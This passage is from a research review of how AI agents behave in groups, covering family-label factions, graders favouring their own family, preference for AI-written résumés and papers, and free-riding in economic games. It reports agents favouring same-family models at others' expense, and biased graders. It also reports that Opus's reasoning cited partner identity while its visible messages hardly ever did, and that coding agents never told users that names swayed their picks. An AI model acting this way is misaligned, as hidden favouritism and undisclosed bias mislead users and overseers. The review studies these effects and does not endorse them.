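| Shuffled labels; real families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 | 0.07–0.17 |
| Shuffled colours; colours shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 | – |

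When agents see true names and split by family, they may be following the names, or agents built on the same model may think alike and so vote alike. Shuffling the labels separates these explanations because it changes the names but not the models. If like-mindedness were the cause, the real families would still have clustered. Instead, the clusters followed the false names in every configuration. In the two elimination and election games, the real families passed the tests only in teams of nine with unequal groups, where shuffling unavoidably gave all the members of one real family the same false name.

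Agents were also unlikely to notice the deception. Without a label, the models named their own family correctly in only 35% of answers. When given a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%.

The splits made teams slower and less successful. On average, teams with true labels took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. These success rates leave out GPQA-Diamond and the largest Exclusion teams, which almost never won under any condition.

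| Game | Agents | Success, no labels | Success, true labels | Extra rounds | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 42% | 76% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 46% | 82% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 38% | 86% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 16% | 37% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 82.5% | 50% | 9% | 35% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | – | 14% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 82% | 75% | 31% | 10% |
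| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 72% | 64% | 15% | 9% |

One GPQA-Diamond transcript shows how a model-family label can lead to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". It had also sent its message to two Qwen teammates. Both replied with the wrong answer, the agent switched to that answer, and the team later elected the teammate this agent had voted for.

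### Are the factions a form of favouritism?

Del Giudice and colleagues argue that the label itself causes the split, and the results with shuffled names support this. It is less clear that agents prefer teammates who share their label, since they may just find the label useful for coordinating. To elect a leader, nine agents have to agree on one of nine candidates with nothing else to distinguish them. "Vote for someone from my family" is a simple rule that others can guess, and economists call this kind of clue a focal point.

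Labelled teams were slower to agree, even though a focal point might be expected to speed agreement. This may be because only a third of the team shares each label, so each family can agree quickly on its own candidate and then get stuck against the others. The results with colours also fit this explanation, since they suggest that a family name such as Qwen works much like an arbitrary group name. In Exclusion, shuffled colours produced clusters at least as strong as real family names did, which would be odd if agents had any special attachment to their family.

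The rules of Exclusion make the label even more useful. The researchers set the winning size equal to the size of the smallest family, so a team of three families with three agents each won when three agents were left. The obvious plan for an agent that could see the labels was to keep its own family and vote out the rest. The instructions told each agent "You WIN the game" if few enough remained, but not whether an agent that had been voted out would share the win. Some agents may have thought they were competing to survive. This probably helps explain why the clusters were so much clearer in Exclusion than in Leader Election.

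Leader Election has a milder version of the same problem. Under its instructions, the leader would be the group's only direct channel to humans and would pass on their orders, which gives agents a reason to care who gets the job. A Qwen model that had been told it was a GPT wrote that supporting a Qwen representative "weakens our collective influence". That sounds like group loyalty, but it is also a sensible response to an election that seems to be about influence.

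GPQA-Diamond is better evidence, because agents could have chosen whichever candidate gave the most convincing answer. They still split by label, though less sharply than in Exclusion. But this experiment measured whose votes agents followed, and no agent had anything to give away, so it can't show whether agents would treat outsiders worse when sharing something valuable.

The choice of models also limits how far the result extends. All five were small by the standards of late 2026, and one of them, Gemma, had a large influence. Leaving Gemma out of the nine-agent teams lowered the clustering score in Leader Election from 0.43 and 0.53 to 0.24 and 0.27. Teams without Gemma still formed factions, so it was not the only cause, but the strength of the effect depends on which models are in the team.

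### Sharing resources with other models

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested stronger models in more realistic work, where helping another agent usually had some downside for the helper. They looked for welfare regard, their term for behaviour that appears to take another agent's interests into account, such as sharing resources or offering comfort. They tested Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings, and each model played both the agent that could help and the agent that needed help.

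Averaged across the settings, the rates at which a model helped its own family and others differed by up to 13 percentage points. Claude and Gemini helped their own families more often than others, and Grok helped its own less often. The results varied widely between settings, as three of them show.

In the job queue, an agent had six computing jobs and just enough time on two shared processors to finish them. A second agent then arrived with six much shorter jobs, none of which could run unless the first agent gave up some of its time. In the test-runner task, an agent had exactly enough capacity for its own six batches of software tests. It could clear all twelve of the other agent's batches by giving up the capacity for one and a half of its own. In the purchasing task, an agent could buy all six items on its list, or give up at least one so that the other agent could buy all eight of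 its cheaper items. Agents received no instructions to share or to compete.

| Agent deciding | Job queue: own model | Job queue: others | Test runner: own model | Test runner: others | Purchasing: own model | Purchasing: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.5% | 17.7% | 75% | 26% | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% | 21.7% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 17.3% | 90% | 85% | 15% | 6% |
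| Grok 4.3 | 3.7% | 41.4% | 50% | 97.5% | 0% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.9% | 18.5% | 100% | 97.5% | 8% | 3% |

The job-queue figures are the share of its own jobs that an agent gave up, and the others are the share of sessions in which it gave anything substantial. Across the five models together, Cassel and colleagues found no significant tendency for agents to favour their own model in any of these tasks. Even Opus's lead of about 5 points in the job queue did not remain significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

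Opus's preference was much clearer in the test-runner task. It gave to another Opus 75% of the time, and 67.5% of the time when the researchers repeated that pairing. The other four models were at least as generous to nearly everyone, except when Grok was paired with another Grok. Opus differed from them mainly in how rarely it gave to other models. The people behind those other agents would have been better off dealing with almost any other model in the test.

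Grok probably appeared to disfavour its own family because Grok agents rarely asked for help. In the job queue, Grok agents that needed help asked for it in only 23% of sessions, while the other models asked in at least 86%. Every model except Gemini gave Grok little help there, and Gemini gave it slightly more than it gave most others. In another setting, a monitoring agent decided whether to step in when one agent abused another, and the victim's words were the same whatever its model label. Grok stepped in 95% of the time for victims labelled Grok and almost always for the rest. The gap nearly disappeared when the victims behaved identically, although Grok's rates were so close to 100% that there was little room for a gap.

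Gemini's preference for its own family came mainly from settings in which agents could comfort a struggling colleague. When managing a subagent that a reviewer had insulted, Gemini comforted Gemini subagents 85% of the time, compared with an average of 35% for other subagents. But Gemini subagents also received the most comfort overall, so part of that gap probably reflects how they reacted to the insults rather than favouritism.

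The researchers tested false names only with Opus. In the purchasing task, they paired it with either another Opus or GPT-5.5, and told it either the other agent's true name or the other model's name. Opus gave money in 55.0% of sessions when the other agent appeared as Opus, and in 20.6% when it appeared as GPT-5.5. The other agent's true identity made almost no difference, as Opus gave to real Opus agents 36.9% of the time and to real GPT-5.5 agents 38.8%. With 320 sessions, this is the strongest evidence that a capable model favours its own family name even when doing so harms its own work.

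Opus may not favour its own model in every setting. In the monitoring task, it initially stepped in for 85% of victims with its own name and 63% of the others, but the gap was under 3 percentage points in a larger repeat. Opus also comforted insulted subagents about equally often whether they were Opus or not. In the test-runner task, it gave almost every time when its instructions made it responsible for both agents' results, and almost never when they stressed its own backlog. The label made the most difference when the instructions gave little detail about Opus's role.

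These models are no longer the newest. In Chen's experiments with arbitrary groups, group labels had almost no effect on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but a model that ignores an arbitrary label such as "Gold" can still respond to the name of a model family such as "Claude".

### Why a model might help its own family

An agent could have a selfish reason to cooperate with a copy of itself. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The usual advice is to defect, but it looks weaker if the other player is likely to make the same choice as you.

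Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If p is the probability that the other player chooses as you do, then:

expected payoff from cooperating = 3p

expected payoff from defecting = p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating has the higher expected value once p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this calculation is valid. It is valid under evidential decision theory, because your choice is evidence about the other player's, but not under causal decision theory, because your choice does not cause theirs.

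Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player was to them, as a percentage. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell as similarity approached 100%, where it went back to defecting. The models' explanations were mainly about their own payoff and rarely about the good of both players. Most of these models may therefore cooperate with near-copies out of self-interest rather than loyalty. Kundu and colleagues also cite work by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other to reason as it did, not on whether they were the same model.

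This calculation explains Opus's generosity poorly. In the test-runner and purchasing tasks, the other agent had nothing to give back, so Opus could not gain from the two thinking alike. Summaries of its reasoning suggest other motives. In one session, Opus argued that "both parties are effectively me" and so it should aim for the best joint result. In another, it trusted the other agent's proposal because it came from the same model. In the repeated Opus pairings, a grading model found that Opus said the other agent's identity had influenced its decision in 14 of 40 test-runner sessions and 10 of 40 purchasing sessions. Opus hardly ever mentioned this in its visible messages, so a person reading only those would probably have missed it.

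Loyalty to the developer is another possibility. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models questions whose answers should not depend on which company the user named. When a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic. In another test, a user with an interesting job had been offered a duller, better-paid one and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can reshape a dull job, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias in these tests, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

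Company loyalty could therefore contribute to Opus's behaviour, but it poorly explains Gemini's, since Gemini comforted models from its own family while being slightly unkind to its maker. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they developed most of their tests on Claude and may have found its weaknesses more easily.

### Grading other models' work

Researchers have studied family preference for longer in models that grade other models' answers. Developers use such graders to compare models and choose training data, and in a team of agents one member often reviews another's work. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models can favour their own writing and linked this to an ability to recognise it. The same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a rival explanation, that a grader may prefer text it can easily predict, and its own text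 is usually the easiest. If so, a model could favour its own answers without recognising them.

The preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how much this can distort the result. They had graders from four older open-weight families choose between pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and no grader saw its own output. The Qwen grader preferred Qwen's answer in 62.0% of comparisons and each of the other families' answers in 46% on average, a gap of 16 points. By the same measure, the Yi grader showed no preference for Yi. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so the researchers kept the answers fixed and compared graders instead:

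family preference = support from the family's own grader − average support from the other graders

The other graders preferred Qwen's answers 54.4% of the time, so Qwen's real preference for its own family was only 7.6 points. Yi's was also 7.6, because its grader had been more lenient than the others towards weak answers. Llama's was 3.4 and Gemma's 8.4. The average of 6.7 points would be enough to change the rankings on a typical leaderboard. In one top ten, it was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models.

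Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to each grader. Answers from the grader's own family were easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61% but did not eliminate it. This supports the explanation that graders prefer familiar text, but the data can't show that familiarity caused the preference. The graders also changed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

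Recent studies of other models mostly agree, with exceptions:

- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that graded medical answers ranked its own more favourably than outside graders did.
- Every grader of answers about images favoured its own in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), though GPT-4o did so relatively little.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports small preferences for their own families in Gemma and Llama graders, of 3.8% and 2.6%, but a Qwen grader that was 2.8% harsher on its own.
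- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong family pattern among frontier models.

In the medical study, hiding model names from the graders removed only about 8% of the bias. This seems to conflict with the results from teams, where the name accounted for nearly all of it. The results probably differ because the two kinds of agent work with different information. A grader reads a full answer, so its preferences in writing style have more opportunity to affect the grade. Agents in Leader Election exchanged only short messages, and the purchasing agent mostly had to decide whether to spend money.

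Names can influence a grader even when the text gives it no reason to prefer one answer. Betley and colleagues asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all four, but the file credited them at random to two older Claude models and two older GPT models. An unbiased agent would have chosen each name 25% of the time. Both agents favoured the names of more capable models, which may just have been a shortcut for judging quality. But on a set of chat questions, each agent also chose answers credited to its own company's stronger model more often than those credited to its rival's. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the answer credited to Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one credited to GPT-4o in 26%, while Codex treated the two alike.

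In the 500 sessions that the researchers checked for each agent, neither agent told the user that the names had affected its choices. Asking for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, which became impartial only when told to load nothing except the questions and answers. An agent reviewing a colleague's code could have the same two biases, one from the name on the code and one from the way it is written.

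## Do agents favour other AI systems over people?

Language models often choose an offer or job application written by a model over a comparable one written by a person. The style of the text seems to explain this better than a preference for AI systems does. In experiments where models were told which side was human, they treated people at least as well as they treated other AI systems. Researchers have yet to measure the effect in live hiring or purchasing.

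### When agents know who is human

Wang and colleagues used a version of Tajfel's allocation task to test whether agents favour other agents over people. They created 64 agents with GPT-4o mini and told them they were all students at the same school. In one condition, they split the agents into two groups. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them the other group was entirely human.

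An agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 gave both recipients the same amount. Lower-numbered columns gave more to the first recipient, who was always the insider when the two came from different groups. In one set of columns, for example, column 7 gave each recipient 12 points, while column 1 gave the insider 18 and the outsider 6. The researchers used three sets, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. The table shows the average column that agents chose.

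| Outsider's loss per point the insider gains | Other group: AI agents | Other group: humans |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When agents divided points between two members of the same group, they averaged between 6.5 and 7.1. Compared with this baseline, they favoured their own group over agents in the other group, most strongly where this hurt the outsider least. They showed no favouritism when the outsiders were human. If agents preferred AI to people, they should have been more biased against human outsiders than against other agents.

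Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which restrains their usual favouritism only when they believe they are dealing with a person. They also showed that this belief can be manipulated, and that agents then favoured insiders over people by between about half a column and five columns. The protection is therefore fragile, but this isn't evidence of hostility to humans, because an agent that no longer believes the other side is human may be treating it as another arbitrary group.

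The agents were also playing students, so it is unclear whether they treated AI as their own side. The experiment used a single small model, now well out of date. It also had no condition in which agents were told nothing about who the other party was, although this is common when an agent deals with strangers online.

### Choosing between AI and human text

An agent that compares adverts or job applications usually has only the text to go on. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models in that position favour AI-written text. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write a rival description of each. The same models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. The prompt did not reveal who had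 written each description.

The models might have preferred AI descriptions because the descriptions were better. To check, the researchers asked 13 human assistants, six for each kind of item, to make the same choices without knowing who wrote each description.

| Item | AI author | People choosing the AI text | Models choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
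| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues count as bias only how much more often the models chose AI-written text than people did. With GPT-4's text, the difference was 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. The result for products is the most striking, because people mostly preferred the human-written descriptions. For papers and films, people also tended to prefer GPT-4's text, so part of the models' preference there may have been justified.

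Six assistants per item type is a very small comparison group, and they were not real shoppers. Another weakness is that the models in the film test wrote their summaries from only a title and a year, so the two versions could differ in content as well as style.

Another problem probably made the bias look smaller than it was. Some models tended to pick whichever text came first, or whichever came second. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, which stops this habit from favouring either author but pulls the result towards 50%. Suppose a model takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the remaining cases chooses the AI text 90% of the time:

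observed rate = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

Job applications show a similar preference. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Each model wrote a new version of the short summary at the top, using the rest of the résumé. It then chose between its own summary and the person's, without seeing the work history or education below. The researchers measured:

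self-preference = probability of choosing its own summary − probability of choosing the other

After adjustment for length, tone, vocabulary and other features that might reflect quality, the five larger models still favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means that it would choose its own summary over a comparable human one about 91% of the time, and the human one about 9% of the time. Smaller models had weaker preferences, and one had none.

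Eighteen people also judged a sample of the pairs for three of the models. All three models consistently picked their own summaries even where these judges thought the human-written one was better. When a model only polished the applicant's own summary, which is probably closer to how many people use AI, the preference was usually weaker but still present in most models.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. They entered each of five candidates twice, once with the human-written summary and once with the evaluating model's own, and had the model choose four of the ten. The versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Because each candidate's two versions differed only in the summary, the wording had far more influence than it would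 among real applicants with different careers.

### Quality, style or loyalty?

Models could prefer AI text because it is better, because of its style, or because they recognise that an AI wrote it and favour it for that reason. Researchers need different controls to separate these explanations.

Blind human judges can help test whether models favour AI text because it is better. Their judgements make quality a poor explanation for the models' preference in the product descriptions, and in the résumés where people preferred the human summary. They can't rule out quality, because a model might notice a real merit that the judges missed. Statistical controls are an even weaker test, because word counts and measures of tone capture only part of what makes a summary good.

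A model's liking for AI text could also be a liking for its own text in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing the data from Laurito and colleagues, in which every model had judged descriptions from all five:

own-model premium = average rate of choosing the AI text when it was the model's own − average rate when it was another model's

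For products, the two rates were 78.8% and 77.5%. Across all three kinds of item, the premium was 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The study would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but could have missed one of 2 or 3. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so they seem to favour AI text in general rather than each favouring its own. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the counts behind the analysis are public.

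In the résumé experiment, Xu and colleagues never asked a model to choose between a person's summary and one from a different model, so their main result can't distinguish a preference for its own text from a preference for AI text generally. When models chose between their own summaries and another model's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 15.5 points after statistical adjustments, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. When the researchers used human judgments as the standard of quality, none of these preferences was statistically significant. An applicant may therefore get most of the advantage by using any capable model, even if the employer uses a different one.

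A preference that all the models share could still be bias towards AI as a group. The best test is to keep the text the same and change who appears to have written it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this with 30 of the French writer Raymond Queneau's retellings of one short story, each in a different style. GPT-4 wrote another version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which version better matched the intended style. They saw the versions with no author labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

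| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The models had no preference between unlabelled texts, but strongly favoured whichever text was labelled as human-written. Swapping the labels moved their choices by 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 for people. The bias persisted when the labels described the authors as "an award-winning AI" and "a human". In a second experiment with texts from 14 models, the effect was 25.8 points.

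This is strong evidence against a general loyalty to AI. But it comes from literature, where readers have particular reasons to value human authorship, and a model might respond differently to a label on a product advert. Laurito and colleagues used no labels, so their experiment can't show how labels would affect choices between products. Still, we wouldn't expect group loyalty to reverse as soon as the group is named, so a shared taste in style is the more likely explanation.

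Work with newer models also points to style. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write 5,500 cover letters and nine of those models score them. The scores depended on features such as readability and how closely the letter matched the job advert. After accounting for these features, the researchers found little sign that the evaluators were responding to anything else about who wrote the letter. The study included no human letters, so it explains why evaluators prefer some models' writing to others' but only suggests why they might prefer a model's writing to a person's.

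Hiding the author may no longer prevent a model from distinguishing human text from AI text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the latest models can recognise AI text about as well as specialised detectors, and can often name the company whose model wrote it. If recognising an AI author has the same effect as reading a label, these models might rate AI text lower. Recognition might equally have no effect unless someone asks about the author. Testing this would require comparing texts whose authors a model can identify with texts whose authors it can't.

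### Newer models and real decisions

The résumé results probably overstate how much wording matters in a complete application. When evaluators saw only the cover letter, Pagan and colleagues found that letters from the most favoured model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.45 points above average on a 10-point scale. Letters from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that applicants can run for free on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below average. When evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. When they saw only the CV, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderate ones.

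Some models still modestly preferred their own writing. With the CV included, the largest preference was 0.22 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none. Even small differences can matter near a cut-off. In the worst combination of writing models, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one because of the model that wrote their letter. Applicants who can't pay for a good model are the most likely to lose a place this way.

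There is also evidence that 2026 models prefer AI text to human text. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation since updated with newer models, paired each of 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with a paper on the same topic written by an AI system. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the AI papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on average on a 10-point scale, and their acceptance rates for the AI papers were 9 to 24 percentage points higher. A model predicted the AI papers' results because running the experiments would have been too expensive. The improvements these papers could report were capped at the level in the matching human papers, so the AI papers did not score higher by inventing larger improvements.

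Human judges who did not know who wrote each paper preferred the human paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the AI paper in 33.3%. But they saw only the 15 pairs in which the models had favoured the AI paper most. This selection makes disagreement with the models more likely, so the gap is probably smaller across all 100 pairs. Li and colleagues also had a model rewrite parts of the human papers without changing their content. Rewriting 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. Better research can't explain the increase, although clearer prose may explain some of it.

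Real decisions are harder to interpret. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts had AI help. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human reviews did, by 0.25 points for human papers and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. At first sight, the 0.38-point difference suggests favouritism towards AI-assisted papers.

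Most of the extra kindness that AI-assisted reviewers showed towards AI-assisted papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. It fell to about 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant, and there was no clear sign of it among accepted papers. AI-assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. This may not be the whole explanation, because one analysis still found extra kindness towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality. The reviewers were also people who could change or ignore the AI's suggestions, so we can't tell from these results what an agent would do alone.

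An employer's records could mislead in the same way. If AI-written applications did well with an AI screener, this might be because stronger candidates used AI more, or because the screener was lenient towards everyone. The hiring experiments avoid this problem by holding the candidate constant, but no one got or lost a job in them, and the models choosing products spent no money. The experiments don't show how often a recruiter would overrule the model, or whether the effect would survive differences in price, experience or reputation. An employer could test its own screening system by sending it matched applications that differ only in whether a person or an AI wrote them. Economists have long used the same method to detect discrimination, by sending employers identical applications under different names.

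## Do agents free-ride when contributing costs them something?

Some agents free-ride when they have to give something up to contribute, while others contribute nearly everything they have. In early 2025, two experiments suggested that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, free-ride much more than models that answer directly. Later experiments don't support this as a general rule. Free-riding varies greatly with the model's developer, the wording of the instructions and the number of rounds. Several of the strongest models of 2026 cooperate more often than not.

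### A public goods game with a choice of rules

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents play 15 rounds of the public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. With all seven agents in one group, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, a loss of 0.77.

Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups with separate pools. One had no sanctions. In the other, members saw what everyone had contributed and had 20 more tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 away. Agents kept what they didn't spend, so they could free-ride a second time by leaving others to pay for the punishments. The software gave agents new numbers every round so they couldn't build reputations or act on grudges.

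In the table, an agent free-rides if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer. The first four models answer directly, and the rest are reasoning models.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding | Chose sanctions | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
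| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

Llama contributed 94% of its tokens, slightly more than people did in the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, whose design this study used. The two o1 models and o3-mini at low effort contributed less than half as much as Llama. But o3-mini contributed more at higher effort settings, the opposite of what we'd expect if more reasoning always led to more free-riding. The high-effort and o1-preview results each come from a single run.

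The models followed four patterns over the 15 rounds. Those without reasoning reached high contributions and kept them up. o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini gave about 10 tokens every round, whatever the others did. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between contributing and holding back.

The agents also explained their choices. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". A Llama agent wanted to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Both cited their own payoff, but only o1-mini had the arithmetic right for a single round. Llama's plan made more sense in the group with sanctions, where it expected a large contribution to earn rewards. When explaining their choice of group, the cooperative models and o1-mini mentioned maximising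 their payoff equally often, about 94% of the time. They differed more when explaining their contributions, with the cooperative models arguing for fostering cooperation in 91.5% of explanations and o1-mini in 28.1%.

People in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. This may have helped the models, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four. The game's rules allow a simple check on how much the punishments cost:

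average payoff without punishment = 40 + 0.6 × average contribution

The 40 is what each agent gets if nobody contributes or punishes. By this formula, Llama's contributions were worth 51.2 tokens per agent, but punishments reduced this to 46.8. GPT-4o contributed less than Llama but almost never punished, and it earned the most of any model. The high-effort o3-mini agents should have earned 47.5 but got only 37.0, less than if none of them had contributed or punished. Punishing free-riders can evidently leave a team worse off than tolerating them.

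Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then varied the settings for Llama and o1-mini, running each variation once. Llama's contributions stayed at 86% or more throughout. When a higher multiplier increased the return on contributions, o1-mini gave even less, 1.4 tokens on average. Describing the game as a community project reduced its free-riding from 69% to 46%. The difference between the two models persisted, but the amount of free-riding depended partly on how the game was described.

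### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

Comparing o1-mini with Llama can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in many other ways. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) avoided this problem by varying the reasoning within one model, GPT-4o. The model played a single round with three other players. Each player had 100 points and either contributed all of them or kept them, and contributions were doubled.

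GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. Making it write five or six reasoning steps first reduced that rate by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

Li and Shirado also compared reasoning models with three models from the same developers that answered directly. The table shows how often each model chose to cooperate.

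| Direct model / reasoning model | Public goods: direct | Public goods: reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: direct | Prisoner's dilemma: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% | 20% | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

The proposed explanation is that quick answers tend to be generous because developers train models to give answers people approve of. A model that works through the possible outcomes, however, will find that a contributor gets back only 50 of its 100 points, whatever the others do. Keeping the points is therefore the dominant move, meaning the one that leaves a model with the most points in every case. Further reasoning about its own payoff gives the model no reason to contribute.

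Li and Shirado also suggest that reasoning methods may retain the competitive approach of programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They don't test this idea, and the arithmetic is enough to explain their results.

The experiments within GPT-4o also have weaknesses. The model generated its own reasoning steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which comes close to instructing itself to free-ride. Asking the model to reflect may also have implied that its first answer was wrong. Since GPT-4o had nearly always contributed, almost any tendency to change its answer would have looked like selfishness. Testing a model that initially kept its points would have helped. Still, cooperation was lower with reasoning in comparisons both within and between models, so reasoning probably did reduce cooperation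 in these models when they played only once.

Free-riders also affected the agents around them. In groups of four that played ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. o1 contributed more when it had GPT-4o partners, but not by enough to make up for the decline. Groups with two of each model started at 57.5% cooperation and ended below 50%.

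### Newer models and longer games

If reasoning helps an agent find the move that benefits it most, it should not always lead to free-riding. In a repeated game, the other players can respond to a selfish move, so an agent may do better by cooperating until the last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found this pattern in some recent models. He had 25 models from seven developers play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other and against simple programs.

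Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and stayed above 54% until round nine. In the tenth and final round, when nobody could retaliate, it never cooperated. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also cooperated in almost every first round, but they still cooperated in about 57% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, though they may not have worked out that the last round is different. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

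Over all rounds, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its ordinary version and 26.5% in its Thinking version, whereas Li and Shirado had found a gap of 93 percentage points between the equivalent Gemini 2.0 models.

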